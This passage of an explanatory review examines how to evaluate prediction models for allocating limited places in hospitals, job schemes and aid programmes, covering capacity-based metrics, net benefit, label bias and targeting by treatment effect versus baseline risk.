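### Extra requirements and more sites

A defender of validation could reply that equal scores only mean the developers required too little of the models. An office that cares about rural applicants can score them separately. Among 25 rural selections, it would find about 12 qualified people with model A and 20 with model B, so even one round of validation would usually distinguish the models. D'Amour and colleagues want developers to do this kind of testing, with requirements and stress tests chosen for the application. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) applies the idea to prostate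 cancer by building clinicians' expectations into a risk model.

The reply works when developers know which difference matters and have recorded it, but they often don't find out until a model has failed. Data from several sites might help, because sites differ in ways that developers don't have to identify in advance. At a second office where half the places go to rural applicants, model A would reach 70 qualified people and model B would reach 80. If the second office had the same 75 to 25 split as the first, the models would tie again.

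Studies of intensive care support using data from several sites. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018) found in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* that testing across many hospitals gave a reasonable estimate of performance at new ones. In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), a model trained on three pooled data sources did as well on a fourth as the best model from any single source. Developers who pool data therefore don't need to know in advance which source resembles the new hospital. Algorithms designed to work across sites did not consistently beat simple pooling.

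Choosing between models that are already good is harder than estimating how well one of them will do. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) compared two rules for choosing among 64 training settings for image classifiers. The first picked the setting with the highest accuracy on held-out images pooled from all available sources. The second shortlisted the best 16 settings by that measure, then preferred those that performed well and evenly across sources when each source was left out of training. Zaveri fixed the second rule before testing it on 14 new sources, which were wildlife cameras and car interiors.

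The second rule gained 0.1 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +1.0, and did worse than the first on nine of the 14 sources. In 11 cases, which rule did better depended on the seed. The experiment shows that a test that resembles deployment is not necessarily a better guide. It used one small network and brief training, so it doesn't show that the approach fails in general.

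Ordinary validation was also a fairly good guide in this study. On eight other sources, for which Zaveri measured all 64 settings, the setting with the best validation score was on average 0.9 points less accurate than the best setting. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) reports that in five of six searches the setting with the best validation score was not the best on at least one outside dataset, but it does not show that this caused a measurable loss. These results concern training settings and average scores, so they do not rule out larger losses for a particular group or seed.

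A hospital with outcome records for its own patients can use them both to test the candidate models and for training. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) used data on 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases to study how many such records a hospital needs to improve on an outside model. They found that with very few records, using the outside model unchanged works best. With more, refitting that model to the hospital's own patients works best, and with enough, the outside data add nothing.

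## The case for scoring a model at the capacity it will face

A hospital that tests candidate models on its own patients still has to decide what to measure. The usual choice is AUC, which some researchers think is a large part of the problem. They would score each model by the outcomes of filling the hospital's actual number of places from that model's list, including any harm from choosing the wrong patients.

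### Gains and lift

Companies that can send an offer to only some of their customers have long used two measures of this kind. *Cumulative gains* is the number of qualified people among the k highest scores. *Lift* compares the top of the list with a random draw:

lift at k = (share qualified among the top k) ÷ (share qualified among everyone).

Precision at k is the share of the k selected cases that have the predicted outcome. For a given population and number of places, gains and lift are each precision at k multiplied by a constant, so all three measures always rank two models in the same order.

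Measures taken at capacity can disagree with AUC. The example of ten applicants in the first section showed that models with equal AUCs can differ at the top of the ranking, and an example by Shmueli shows that the model with the higher AUC can be the worse one. A model ranks 24 people, 12 of them qualified, with an AUC of 0.938. Shmueli then swaps the people in 6th and 8th place, which puts two more pairs in the wrong order, and those in 12th and 16th place, which corrects four pairs. The AUC rises to 0.951. Under the new ranking, a programme with six or seven places would reach one fewer qualified person, while one with 12 to 15 places would reach one more.

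The same thing happens with real data. Shmueli cites a study by Martens and colleagues in which models predicted which bank customers would buy two financial products. One model had the highest AUC, but another had the highest lift among the top 1% of customers. Combining the two raised the AUC further but gave a lower lift than the second model alone.

Critics object to lift because, unlike AUC, it depends on how common qualified people are. Shmueli tested this on a Portuguese bank's marketing records by drawing samples in which 5%, 11.7% or 20% of customers had accepted an offer. The same model had the highest lift where acceptances were rarest. This is a good reason not to compare lifts between populations. With a lift of 8 where 5% of people qualify, 40% of the places go to qualified people, but with a lift of 3 where 20% qualify, 60% do. The objection doesn't apply when an office compares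 two models on the same people, and an office that expects the share of qualified people to change can resample its test data as Shmueli did.

### Net benefit

Lift takes no account of the harm done by selecting the wrong person, such as the side effects of an unnecessary treatment. Medical researchers often use *net benefit*, which does:

NB = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

Here n is the number of patients, TP (true positives) is the number of qualified patients the model selects, and FP (false positives) is the number of other patients it selects. The threshold t is the risk at which a doctor would be indifferent between treating and not treating. If treating a qualified patient brings a benefit B and treating anyone else does harm H, indifference at t means tB = (1 − t)H. The harm of a false positive is therefore t/(1 − t) times the benefit of a true positive. *Uncertainty and the Value of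 Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* gives the example of aggressive treatment after a heart attack for patients whose risk of death exceeds 2%. Anyone who accepts that threshold considers the benefit of one true positive equal to the harm of 49 false positives.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 will deteriorate, and doctors want closer monitoring for anyone with a risk of at least 20%. That threshold implies that the harm of monitoring a patient unnecessarily is a quarter of the benefit of monitoring one who will deteriorate. If the model puts 150 patients at or above 20% and 60 of them deteriorate, its net benefit is 60/1,000 − (90/1,000) × 0.25 = 0.0375. This is equivalent to finding 37.5 patients who will deteriorate per 1,000, with no false alarms. The net benefit is 0 for monitoring nobody and −0.125 for monitoring everybody.

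Doctors may disagree about t, so researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of thresholds. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains how to read these *decision curves*, which normally include lines for treating everybody and treating nobody. According to the review *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, few studies of machine learning in cardiac surgery report net benefit, and a large comparison that did found that machine learning had only a modest advantage over the established risk score.

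*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) shows that the mean squared error of a model's probabilities is, apart from a rescaling, a weighted average of net benefit over all thresholds. A model can therefore reduce its squared error by doing better at thresholds that no doctor would use. The paper proposes averaging only over the relevant thresholds, such as 5% to 20%.

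None of this limits the number of people selected. In the example above, the hospital would need 150 monitored beds. Suppose it has k places and every model puts at least k patients above the threshold. If the hospital fills all its places, FP equals k − TP, and the formula becomes

NB = (TP/n) × 1/(1 − t) − (k/n) × t/(1 − t).

The last term is the same for every model, so the model that reaches more qualified patients has the higher net benefit at any threshold t. The threshold still matters when the hospital decides whether to fill its last few places.

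### Three intensive care beds

Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, call the net benefit that a hospital can achieve with limited resources *realized net benefit*. If the hospital admits patients in order of their scores, the formula stays the same but counts only the k patients who get a bed:

RNB = TPₖ/n − (FPₖ/n) × t/(1 − t).

One of their case studies concerns a hypothetical model for admission to an intensive care unit with only three free beds. As an invented example, suppose that six of the 20 patients on a ward have a predicted risk above a threshold of 20%, and that four of the six need intensive care: the first, second, fourth and fifth on the list. With enough beds for all six, the net benefit is 4/20 − (2/20) × 0.25 = 0.175. With beds for only the first three, it is 2/20 − (1/20) × 0.25 = 0.0875, half as much.

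Singh and colleagues also consider a limit that the hospital can relax by converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk. A converted bed is no longer available for surgery, so the hospital might require a risk of 50%, at which the harm of a false positive equals the benefit of a true positive. If only the top four patients exceed 50%, the hospital converts one bed for the fourth. The realized net benefit rises to 0.1375 because that patient needs intensive care, and would have fallen to 0.0375 otherwise. In Singh and colleagues' case study, convertible beds also recovered some of the lost benefit but made false positives more harmful.

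### Simulating the hospital's work

These formulas assume that everyone selected receives the treatment. Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, studied what happens when some don't. They simulated a programme at Stanford Hospital for advance care planning, which means discussing and recording what care seriously ill patients want. A model predicted each new patient's risk of dying within 12 months, and the programme offered planning to those at high risk. An experienced nurse had reviewed the records of 178 patients, without seeing the predictions, to judge who was suitable for planning. Against these judgements, the model had an AUC of 0.86.

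The researchers measured utility by health spending in the six months after discharge. They put spending at $28,613 for a suitable patient who received planning and $37,085 for one who did not. For an unsuitable patient, it was $14,970 with planning and $11,646 without. A correct offer therefore saves $8,472 and a wrong one wastes $3,324, so an offer breaks even when the patient has a 28% chance of being suitable.

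Jung and colleagues then simulated 5,000 days with about nine admissions each. The best case assumed that every suitable patient whom the model flagged received planning. Planning for up to one patient a day achieved just under half of the best-case benefit, and planning for up to five achieved nearly all of it. When planning took two days on average, some patients went home before receiving it, and the benefit fell to about 75% of the best case. Adding a limit of three patients a day and a 10% refusal rate reduced it to about 65%. Reaching half of the missed patients after discharge raised it to 76%. At every starting capacity, this did more good than planning for one extra patient a day in hospital.

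The simulation probably understates the effect of limited capacity because the daily limit applied only to suitable patients. Unsuitable patients flagged by the model took up no staff time in the simulation, but in a real hospital they would compete for the same appointments.

Mišić, Rajaram and Gabel (2021), in *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*, compared four models under different staff schedules. The models predicted which surgical patients would return to hospital through the emergency department within 30 days. Of 19,331 admissions to a hospital of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), 5% led to such a readmission. On each working day, a simulated clinician saw up to eight of the available patients, starting with those at highest predicted risk. HOSPITAL and LACE are existing scoring rules, and the other two models are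 logistic regressions. The last three columns give the number of patients seen who later returned:

| Model | AUC | Net benefit (t = 10%) | Mondays only | Mondays and Wednesdays | Monday to Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOSPITAL | 0.717 | 0.49% | 86 | 173 | 437 |
| LACE | 0.737 | 0.50% | 91 | 178 | 456 |
| Regression without laboratory results | 0.728 | 0.53% | 155 | 263 | 502 |
| Regression with laboratory results | 0.854 | 1.81% | 258 | 423 | 672 |

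LACE and the regression without laboratory results have similar AUCs and net benefits, but a clinician who worked only on Mondays would see 155 of the returning patients with the regression and 91 with LACE. LACE uses the length of the hospital stay, which nobody knows until the patient is about to leave, so on a Monday the clinician could use it only for patients going home that day. The regression could score patients as soon as their surgery ended. AUC and net benefit don't reflect this difference because they don't depend on when a prediction becomes available.

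However, the model with the highest AUC did best under every schedule, so a hospital that relied on AUC would have chosen correctly. It could not have learned from AUC how much the choice mattered, though, because that depended on the schedule. With a Monday-only schedule, the best model found three times as many returning patients as the HOSPITAL score, but with a five-day schedule it found only about one and a half times as many.

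In the simulation, the Monday clinics cost $72,600 over the whole period. Readmissions would cost about $3.7 million among the patients seen using the best model and $1.25 million among those seen using HOSPITAL. The clinics would therefore cover their cost by preventing about 2% of those readmissions with the best model, or about 6% with HOSPITAL. Mišić and colleagues assumed that the clinics would prevent 10% of readmissions for every kind of patient.

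### Two large gains and their baselines

*Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (Fraiman and Fraiman, 2026) proposes a measure, M, that penalises a model for flagging more people than the organisation can handle. M is the share of qualified people whom the model flags, multiplied by capacity ÷ (number flagged) if the number flagged exceeds capacity. The model that flagged 150 patients, including 60 of the 100 who deteriorated, would have an M of 0.6 × 40/150 = 0.16 in a hospital with 40 monitored beds. This assumes that staff choose among the flagged patients at random. If they instead chose the 40 patients with the highest scores, and 30 of those deteriorated, they would reach 30% of all the patients who deteriorated.

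Fraiman and Fraiman tested their approach on Taiwanese credit card records, resampled so that 2% of clients defaulted. A bank able to review 600 of 10,000 clients would find about 60 of the 200 future defaulters with their version of a random forest, a common prediction method. With the forest's standard cutoff, it would find fewer than one. They report this as a 187-fold improvement, but the standard cutoff flagged so few clients that almost all of the 600 reviews went unused. Their version changes only the cutoff, so a bank would do about as well by reviewing the 600 clients the standard forest scored highest. A bank that chose 600 clients at random would find 12 defaulters, so the lift is about 5.

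They also made a fairer comparison, using a method that scores each client by the outcomes of similar clients. The method found more defaulters when they chose the number of similar clients to suit the bank's capacity rather than for accuracy, even when the bank reviewed the highest-scoring clients in both cases. The advantage was largest where defaults were rarest.

Ferzana (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, reports that "allocation-aware" decisions increase utility by 18–25% without any change in predictive accuracy. The figure comes from a simulation of 500 emergency patients who compete for 50 imaging slots and 30 monitored beds. One policy gives these resources to patients whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed threshold, until none are left. The other gives them to the patients with the highest utility, defined as illness severity times the reduction in risk that the resource would bring.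 Ferzana scores both policies on that utility, minus a penalty for severely ill patients who get nothing. The second policy was almost certain to score higher because it ranked patients by nearly the same measure used to score it. A real hospital would have to estimate each patient's utility, and the simulation does not test how well it could. Ferzana describes the experiment as a conceptual demonstration, not a realistic model of a clinic.

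### Training for the decision

A better metric helps an organisation choose among finished models, while *decision-focused learning* trains the model on the loss from the decision. In the earlier example of two people who want the last place, with true chances of 0.50 and 0.40 of being qualified, a model with small errors ranked the wrong person first. A model that predicted 0.9 and 0.1 would have large errors but rank them correctly. Training on decision loss therefore favours this second model, even though training on squared error favours the first.

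Decision loss is hard to train on directly because it changes only when people swap places in the ranking. Training improves a model in many small steps, and most of them leave the ranking unchanged, so the loss gives no indication of which direction is better. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2022), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, therefore train on a substitute that is never smaller than the decision loss and changes gradually with the predictions. Vickers, Hollingsworth and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis*, similarly suggest training medical models on net benefit. They expect this to do more good than training on squared error in some cases, but describe the evidence as preliminary.

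*Differentiating Through Dual Prices* (Haghi, Salmani and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to services such as housing assistance, where people arrive one at a time and need an immediate decision. Each scarce resource has a price, set so that average demand stays within capacity, and each person gets the option with the highest predicted outcome minus its price. If a family's predicted outcome is 0.7 with housing and 0.4 without, and the price of housing is 0.25, the family gets housing, because 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45, which is more than 0.4.

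Haghi and colleagues fit the predictions and calculate the prices together, whereas the method they compare against fits the predictions first and calculates the prices afterwards. At each step of training, they find the prices that follow from the current predictions and use past records to estimate how much good the resulting allocation would do. They then adjust the predictions to increase that estimate, taking into account that new predictions also change the prices.

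The test used six datasets, three of them real, in a simulation where people have to wait if a resource has run out. The standard method predicted outcomes more accurately, but its average demand exceeded capacity on four datasets, by up to 16%. The new method's average demand stayed within capacity on all six. On the dataset with the largest overrun, which was synthetic, the new method achieved 72% more value and halved the average wait.

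Results on other datasets were mixed. On one built from census records, the new method achieved 15% less value than the standard one and did better only if waiting was costly enough. On another, 30% of people would benefit from treatment and there was capacity to treat 25%. The new method used only 60% of that capacity but still achieved slightly more value than the standard one. An organisation might also be able to correct a small overrun just by raising the price, which the experiments did not test.

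### Disputed values, changing capacity and noise

Any measure that counts harms and benefits must assign them values, which people may dispute. Jung and colleagues admit that health spending is a convenient substitute for the real aim of advance care planning, which is care that follows patients' wishes. Even using their spending figures, the threshold could lie anywhere between 4% and 76% if each of the four amounts could be 10% higher or lower, independently of the others. The extremes are unlikely, because an error in one amount would often affect the others in the same direction. The dispute also matters less to a programme that is certain to fill its places, since the threshold then has no effect on which model scores best, but only if every qualified person counts equally.

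The relative value of correct and unnecessary admissions can also depend on how full the hospital is. *Facilitating Safe Discharge Through Predicting Disease Progression in Moderate Coronavirus Disease 2019* tested models that predict which patients will later need oxygen, to help decide whom to admit. A model based on clinical signs alone was better than admitting everybody only at risk thresholds above 15%, which suit a hospital short of beds. Adding one of three blood measurements appeared to extend the useful range down to 5%, a threshold for when beds are less scarce and the hospital would accept 19 unnecessary admissions for each correct one.

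Capacity also changes, and the best model may change with it. Shmueli notes that an organisation cannot simply fill the first places from one model's list and the rest from another's, because both lists rank the same people. The organisation can instead compare models over the range of capacities it expects, as Mišić and colleagues did. Sometimes the predictions affect capacity. In *Machine Learning for Intensive Care Unit Length-of-Stay Prediction*, a simulated unit used predicted lengths of stay to plan admissions. When a model underestimated them, the unit expected more free beds than it had and admitted too many patients.

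Measures that depend on a few people or a single threshold are noisy. For the HOSPITAL score in the UCLA data, the 95% interval for AUC ran from 0.702 to 0.733, about 2% either side of the estimate. The interval for net benefit ran from 0.30% to 0.66%, more than a third either side, even with over 19,000 admissions. A programme that enrols 1.3% of patients and has 10,000 validation records can check only 130 selections. If half of those people are qualified, the margin of error for precision is about nine percentage points. *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA* (2023) suggests collecting more data before changing practice when the uncertainty is too large. Averaging over several plausible capacities also reduces the noise a little, because it uses more of the ranking, though still less of it than AUC uses.

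## The case for predicting who benefits instead of who is at risk

Precision at k, lift and net benefit all depend on which outcome an organisation counts. If a hospital counts expensive patients as qualified, the model that best identifies expensive patients will score highest on these measures, even if the programme is meant for the sickest. Some researchers therefore think the choice of outcome matters more than the choice of metric. Many of them add that illness is the wrong outcome too, because a place in the programme helps only if it changes what happens to the person who gets it.

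### Three labels for one care programme

A model's *label* is the outcome it learns to predict. The care programme's algorithm used cost of care as its label, although Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. More accurate predictions of total cost would therefore still rank Black patients too low for their needs.

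The researchers simulated replacing White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients the hospital automatically identified for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model would probably raise the share less, because the simulation compared patients by their illnesses in the year the algorithm had to predict.

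A second experiment was closer to what a developer could do. The researchers trained three models in the same way but with different labels. The table describes the held-out patients in the top 3% of each model's scores. Avoidable costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
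|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of the three models is the best at finding the outcome it was trained to predict, so validating each on its own label would reveal no problem. The first and third models are almost equally good at finding avoidable costs, but the third selects almost twice as many Black patients.

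The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758, with no change to the features or training method.

All these labels describe how ill or expensive a patient will be, not how much the programme would help. Health systems assume that benefit rises with need, and the labels identify the right patients only if that is true.

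### When the people at highest risk gain least

Each person has two *potential outcomes*: Y(1), which would follow if the person got the resource, and Y(0), which would follow if not. Let Y be 1 if a patient has to go into hospital and 0 otherwise. For patients with features x,

baseline risk = E[Y(0) | x], and

treatment effect = E[Y(0) − Y(1) | x].

A patient's treatment effect is how much the resource reduces that patient's risk. If every avoided admission counts equally, limited places are best given to the patients with the largest treatment effects.

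Suppose a programme has 100 places for 300 patients, who fall into three groups of 100. The sickest have advanced disease that a nurse can do little about, while many in the middle group only need better medication.

| Group | Admissions without the programme | Admissions with it | Admissions avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| Medium risk | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Lowest risk | 20 | 14 | 6 |

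Giving the places to the highest-risk group avoids four admissions, drawing lots avoids ten on average, and giving them to the medium-risk group avoids 20. A model that predicted every patient's baseline risk exactly would give the highest-risk group priority, and its AUC on patients outside the programme would be 0.77. Ranking the groups by treatment effect would produce an AUC of only 0.37 on the same patients, because it puts the highest-risk group last. Validation would therefore strongly favour the risk model, even though using it would avoid 16 fewer admissions.

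Models trained on past records often do not predict baseline risk either, because, as Liu and colleagues note, such records mix people who received help with people who did not. If the hospital had enrolled the whole medium-risk group in earlier years, its records would show an admission rate of 30%. A model trained on them would underestimate the group's admission rate if it lost its places.

### Estimating a rule's value from a trial

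Nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without treatment, so no dataset contains the true individual treatment effects needed to validate a model. Researchers can still estimate average effects for groups from a randomised trial, because chance alone decides who receives the treatment. They can also use the trial to estimate how well a targeting rule would have worked, even if the trial didn't follow that rule.

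Suppose a trial assigns job training by coin toss to half of 1,000 jobseekers, and an office wants to evaluate a rule that would select 400 of them for training. About 200 of those 400 received training in the trial, and 70% of these found work. Of the 600 the rule would leave out, about 300 received no training, and 30% of these found work. Under the rule, about 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 46% of all jobseekers would find work. If 60% of the untrained people among the 400 found work, about 42% of all jobseekers would find work without any training, so the rule adds about four percentage points.

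The calculation uses only the people whose treatment in the trial happened to match the rule. Let Y now be a good outcome, such as finding work, let T be 1 for people who received the treatment and 0 for the others, and let p be the chance of receiving it. For a rule π, the general formula is

value of π = E[π(x) × T × Y/p + (1 − π(x)) × (1 − T) × Y/(1 − p)].

The people used to evaluate a rule must be different from those used to develop it, or the estimate will be too high. One person's treatment must also not affect other people's outcomes, which may not be true if trained jobseekers compete for the same vacancies. The result applies only to people like those in the trial.

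*Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) uses a trial that measured participants' profits as an example. An algorithm used one part of the data to choose cut-offs for age and for a ranking of participants by their community, and the value of the resulting rule was estimated on the other part. Treating everybody had the highest estimated value, but the rule came close at a quarter of the cost.

A *doubly robust* estimate reduces the noise by adding a prediction model. Suppose a model predicts a 0.5 chance that a person finds work with training and a 0.4 chance without it, and the trial assigned training by coin toss. If the person received training and found work, the method corrects the first figure to 0.5 + (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = 1.5, which makes the estimated effect 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1. If the person received training and found no work, the estimated effect is −0.9. Neither number is a sensible estimate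 for one person, but the average over many people is right if either the prediction model or the assumed chance of treatment is correct, and in a trial the chance of treatment is known.

### Five trials and two different results

Sharma and Wilder (2025), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, used doubly robust estimates to compare three ways of allocating a treatment: by baseline risk, by estimated effect and at random. Their data came from the same five trials that Casacuberta and Hardt used:

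| Treatment | Participants in the analysis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Small school classes | 3,712 | Kindergarten test scores |
| Grants to very poor households | 796 | Household spending |
| Job training | 722 | Income |
| Acupuncture | 401 | Headache severity after a year |
| Licorice gargle | 236 | Throat pain four hours after surgery |

In most of the trials, people at higher baseline risk tended to have larger estimated benefits, but for job training the estimated benefit was about the same at all risk levels. The uncertainty was large in every trial, and baseline risk left much of the variation in estimated effects unexplained.

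The researchers then trained a model on the trial data to predict the intervention's effect on each person, and evaluated the three strategies on people left out of the training data. Targeting by predicted effect was clearly better than targeting by risk only in the largest trial, which tested small classes. It appeared better for job training, but the confidence intervals overlapped. The other three trials showed no clear difference. Targeting by risk tended to do better than random selection, but those intervals overlapped in all five trials. With data of this size and quality, an organisation would have had little reason to target by predicted effect instead of risk.

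In a second analysis, Sharma and Wilder ranked people by their individual doubly robust estimates instead of by effects predicted from features. These estimates include the outcome that each person went on to have. This time, targeting by effect did significantly better than targeting by risk in all five trials. No deployed model could use these estimates, because the outcomes have not happened yet when the organisation allocates its places. Sharma and Wilder use the analysis to represent a model that predicts effects very accurately.

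Even for that purpose, the analysis probably exaggerates the gain. In the job training example, the estimated effect is 1.1 if the trained person found work and −0.9 if they didn't, which is partly luck. Ranking people by these estimates selects the lucky ones, and evaluating the selection with the same outcomes counts their luck as benefit. The analysis would show a gain even if the treatment helped everyone equally.

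Sharma and Wilder also imitated records from outside a trial, where people who receive help may differ from those who do not. They removed up to 40% of the data, starting with treated people who had done unusually well and untreated people who had done unusually badly. For small classes, the advantage of targeting by predicted effect over targeting by risk shrank to nothing. In the analysis that used people's actual outcomes, targeting by effect still did at least as well as targeting by risk. Sharma and Wilder conclude that a lack of rich data is a bigger obstacle than bias, but much of their support comes from the analysis that counts luck as benefit.

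### Reminders for students

Risk-based targeting clearly failed in a much larger trial. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analysed text and email reminders for community college students in New York to renew their financial aid applications. In 2017, a random half of 25,167 students received the reminders, and 43% of them applied by the priority deadline, compared with 37% of the other half.

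Suppose that the colleges could have sent reminders to only half of the students. An obvious choice would be those least likely to apply on their own, since they have the most room to improve. Athey and colleagues compared this with other rules, using the trial data to estimate what each would have achieved. For every 1,000 students, their estimates imply roughly these results:

| Who gets the 500 reminders | Extra students who apply on time |
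|---|---|
| Those least likely to apply on their own | 20 |
| A random half | 34 |
| Those with the largest effects, as estimated by a causal forest | 47 |
| Those with the largest effects, as estimated by a simple model of baseline risk | 52 |

A *causal forest* repeatedly divides people into groups whose measured treatment effects differ as much as possible, then combines the results of thousands of these divisions. The simple model first predicts each student's chance of applying without a reminder. It then assumes that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of applying by the same factor, which is estimated from the trial. If that factor were 1.35, a student with a 50% chance would gain about seven percentage points, while students with a 5% or 95% chance would gain less than two. The model therefore ranks students with intermediate chances first.

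The reminders seem to have worked best for students who were already close to applying, and they had less effect on students who had dropped out. Targeting the students most likely to apply also worked well. Nobody could have been sure of this before the trial, so a college relying on a risk model alone would have had to guess whether to start with the students most or least likely to apply.

The simple model probably did better than the causal forest because estimates of the effects are noisy even in a trial of this size. Its success also shows that a risk prediction can be valuable once a trial has established how risk relates to benefit. The stakes were low, though, because reminders are cheap and did no apparent harm, so the colleges could send them to everyone.

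### One effect model, three decisions

A model of treatment effects can also be good enough for one decision and not for another. In *The Missing Link*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Kreuter (2024) trained such a model on the records of 5,000 German jobseekers from 2016 and tested it on jobseekers from 2018. The features were real, but the researchers simulated the outcomes so that they would know the true effects. They used its estimates for three decisions: helping everybody with a positive estimated effect, helping the k people with the largest estimated effects, and getting the most benefit from a fixed budget when some people cost more to help than others.

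They then measured how closely each selection matched the one based on the true effects. When the budget covered fewer than half of the jobseekers, helping everyone with a positive estimate gave the closest match, because it requires only the sign of each effect. Covariate shift between the training and test data made the top-k selection much worse when places were few, but affected the other two less. Measuring only the model's prediction error would not have revealed this difference.

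The study used one shift and one way of simulating outcomes. It also measured agreement on who was selected rather than the benefit they received, so replacing someone with a person who would gain almost as much counted as a full error. The loss of utility may have been much smaller than the loss of agreement.

### Risk is easier to learn

Defenders of risk-based targeting reply that a good estimate of risk can be more useful than a poor estimate of benefit. Benefit can be much harder to estimate. If about half of a group will have the outcome, estimating a treatment's effect takes roughly four times as many people as estimating the baseline risk with the same precision, because the estimate compares two halves of the group. If effects also vary only a fifth as much as risks do, distinguishing one group from another multiplies the number of people needed by 25, for a total of roughly 100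 times as many. Risk models can also use ordinary records from before a programme began, while estimating effects usually requires a trial.

Ranking patients by risk sometimes also ranks them correctly by benefit. A drug that halves everyone's risk reduces an 80% risk by 40 percentage points and a 20% risk by only 10. *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects from randomised trials* (Philipona, Mainetti and colleagues, 2026) uses a treatment like this to argue that baseline risk often affects how much patients benefit.

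A simulation study compared two methods on trials of different sizes. *Risk modelling* predicts each patient's baseline risk and then estimates how the treatment effect varies with it, much like the simple model for the student reminders. *Effect modelling* lets each feature influence the treatment effect separately. With 500 participants, risk modelling had smaller errors in most scenarios and was never worse. With 5,000, effect modelling was better in about half of the scenarios and risk modelling in about a quarter, though the differences were mostly small.

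These results favour simple models in small trials, and most clinical trials have fewer than 500 participants. An organisation that uses risk modelling still needs a trial to find out whether benefit rises or falls with risk. The method also misses features that change the benefit without changing the risk, though Philipona and colleagues believe such features are rare.

### Helping the worst-off as a goal in itself

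Another reply is that an organisation may want to help the people in greatest need even if others would gain more. Liu and colleagues accept this as a legitimate reason for targeting by risk, but want organisations to state the goal openly so that people can debate it.

One way to do so is to give more weight to benefits for people at higher risk. In the hospital example, an avoided admission in the highest-risk group would have to count more than five times as much as one in the medium-risk group to justify giving the highest-risk patients the places. Sharma and Wilder calculated similar weights for their trials. With 10% of the data removed, targeting small classes by risk was the better choice only if a policymaker valued test-score gains at least about 4.5 times as much for a child at the 75th percentile of risk as for one at the 25th. For the grants and the gargle, targeting by risk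 did at least as well even with equal weights.

In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) studied the same trade-off in a cash transfer programme in Kenya. They found that choosing recipients only by how poor they were was unattractive unless the planner had an extreme preference for redistribution. In a 2022 version, they noted that a planner with simpler prediction models could reach a different conclusion, so the answer depends partly on how well the models capture differences in benefit.

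Weights cannot represent every reason for putting need first. Some people believe that those in greatest need have a claim to help regardless of how much it improves a measured outcome, and Sharma and Wilder acknowledge that targeting by vulnerability may be more appropriate in that case. But if the aim is to improve the lives of the worst-off, an organisation still has to know whether its programme works for them. Athey and colleagues suggest using effect estimates to identify the people a programme fails to help and then designing something better for them. For example, a student who has dropped out may need support other than a text message about a deadline.

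## The case for weighing accuracy against capacity

A hospital or employment office that wants to do more good can pay for better predictions, more places or a better service. Some researchers therefore judge a gain in accuracy by comparing the utility it adds with what the same money would achieve elsewhere.

### The prediction-access ratio

Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, makes this comparison with the *prediction-access ratio*:

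PAR = (utility gained from a small increase in capacity) ÷ (utility gained from a small improvement in prediction).

If the ratio is 5, the extra capacity does five times as much good as the better predictions, so it is the better investment unless it costs more than five times as much.

To calculate the ratio, Perdomo assumes that treatment effects follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. He measures the model's accuracy by R², the share of the variation in effects that its predictions explain, and writes γ for the square root of R². If the places go to the share α of people with the largest predicted effects, the utility per member of the population is

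V = αμ + γσφ(z).

Here z is the value that a share α of a standard normal distribution exceeds, and φ(z) is the height of its curve at z. A lottery would achieve αμ, and prediction adds the rest.

As an example, suppose a training scheme raises participants' earnings by €1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of €2,000, and a model predicts the effects with an R² of 0.16. For every 1,000 people in the population, the formula gives these results:

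| Places now | Gain from ten more places | R² that would give the same gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | €25,700 | 0.44 |
| 50 | €22,800 | 0.26 |
| 200 | €16,600 | 0.18 |

With 20 places, a better model can improve the choice of at most 20 people, while ten more places help ten more people. With 200 places, the better model improves many more choices, and the next people on the list have less to gain.

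Perdomo proves that, when capacity is below 5% and effects vary a lot compared with their average, the ratio is roughly γ/α for equal increases in α and γ. A model that explains only 1% of the variation has a γ of 0.1, so in a programme that serves 1% of people (α = 0.01) the ratio is about 10.

The size of the ratio depends partly on the units. Ten more places is a 50% increase for a programme with 20 places, but raising γ from 0.40 to 0.41 is only a 2.5% increase. If the programme increased each by 10%, two more places would add about €5,200 and the better predictions about €3,900. The case for more places is therefore strongest when the cost per place stays about constant and better predictions require new data on the whole population.

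Improving the service is a third option. If better teaching raised the average effect by €100, a scheme with 20 places would gain €2,000, about as much as it would gain by raising the model's R² from 0.16 to 0.18.

Perdomo limits his conclusions to programmes that benefit most people and whose costs the planner knows. He also assumes that the planner can predict treatment effects directly, which is often difficult.

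### Finding the people who are worst off

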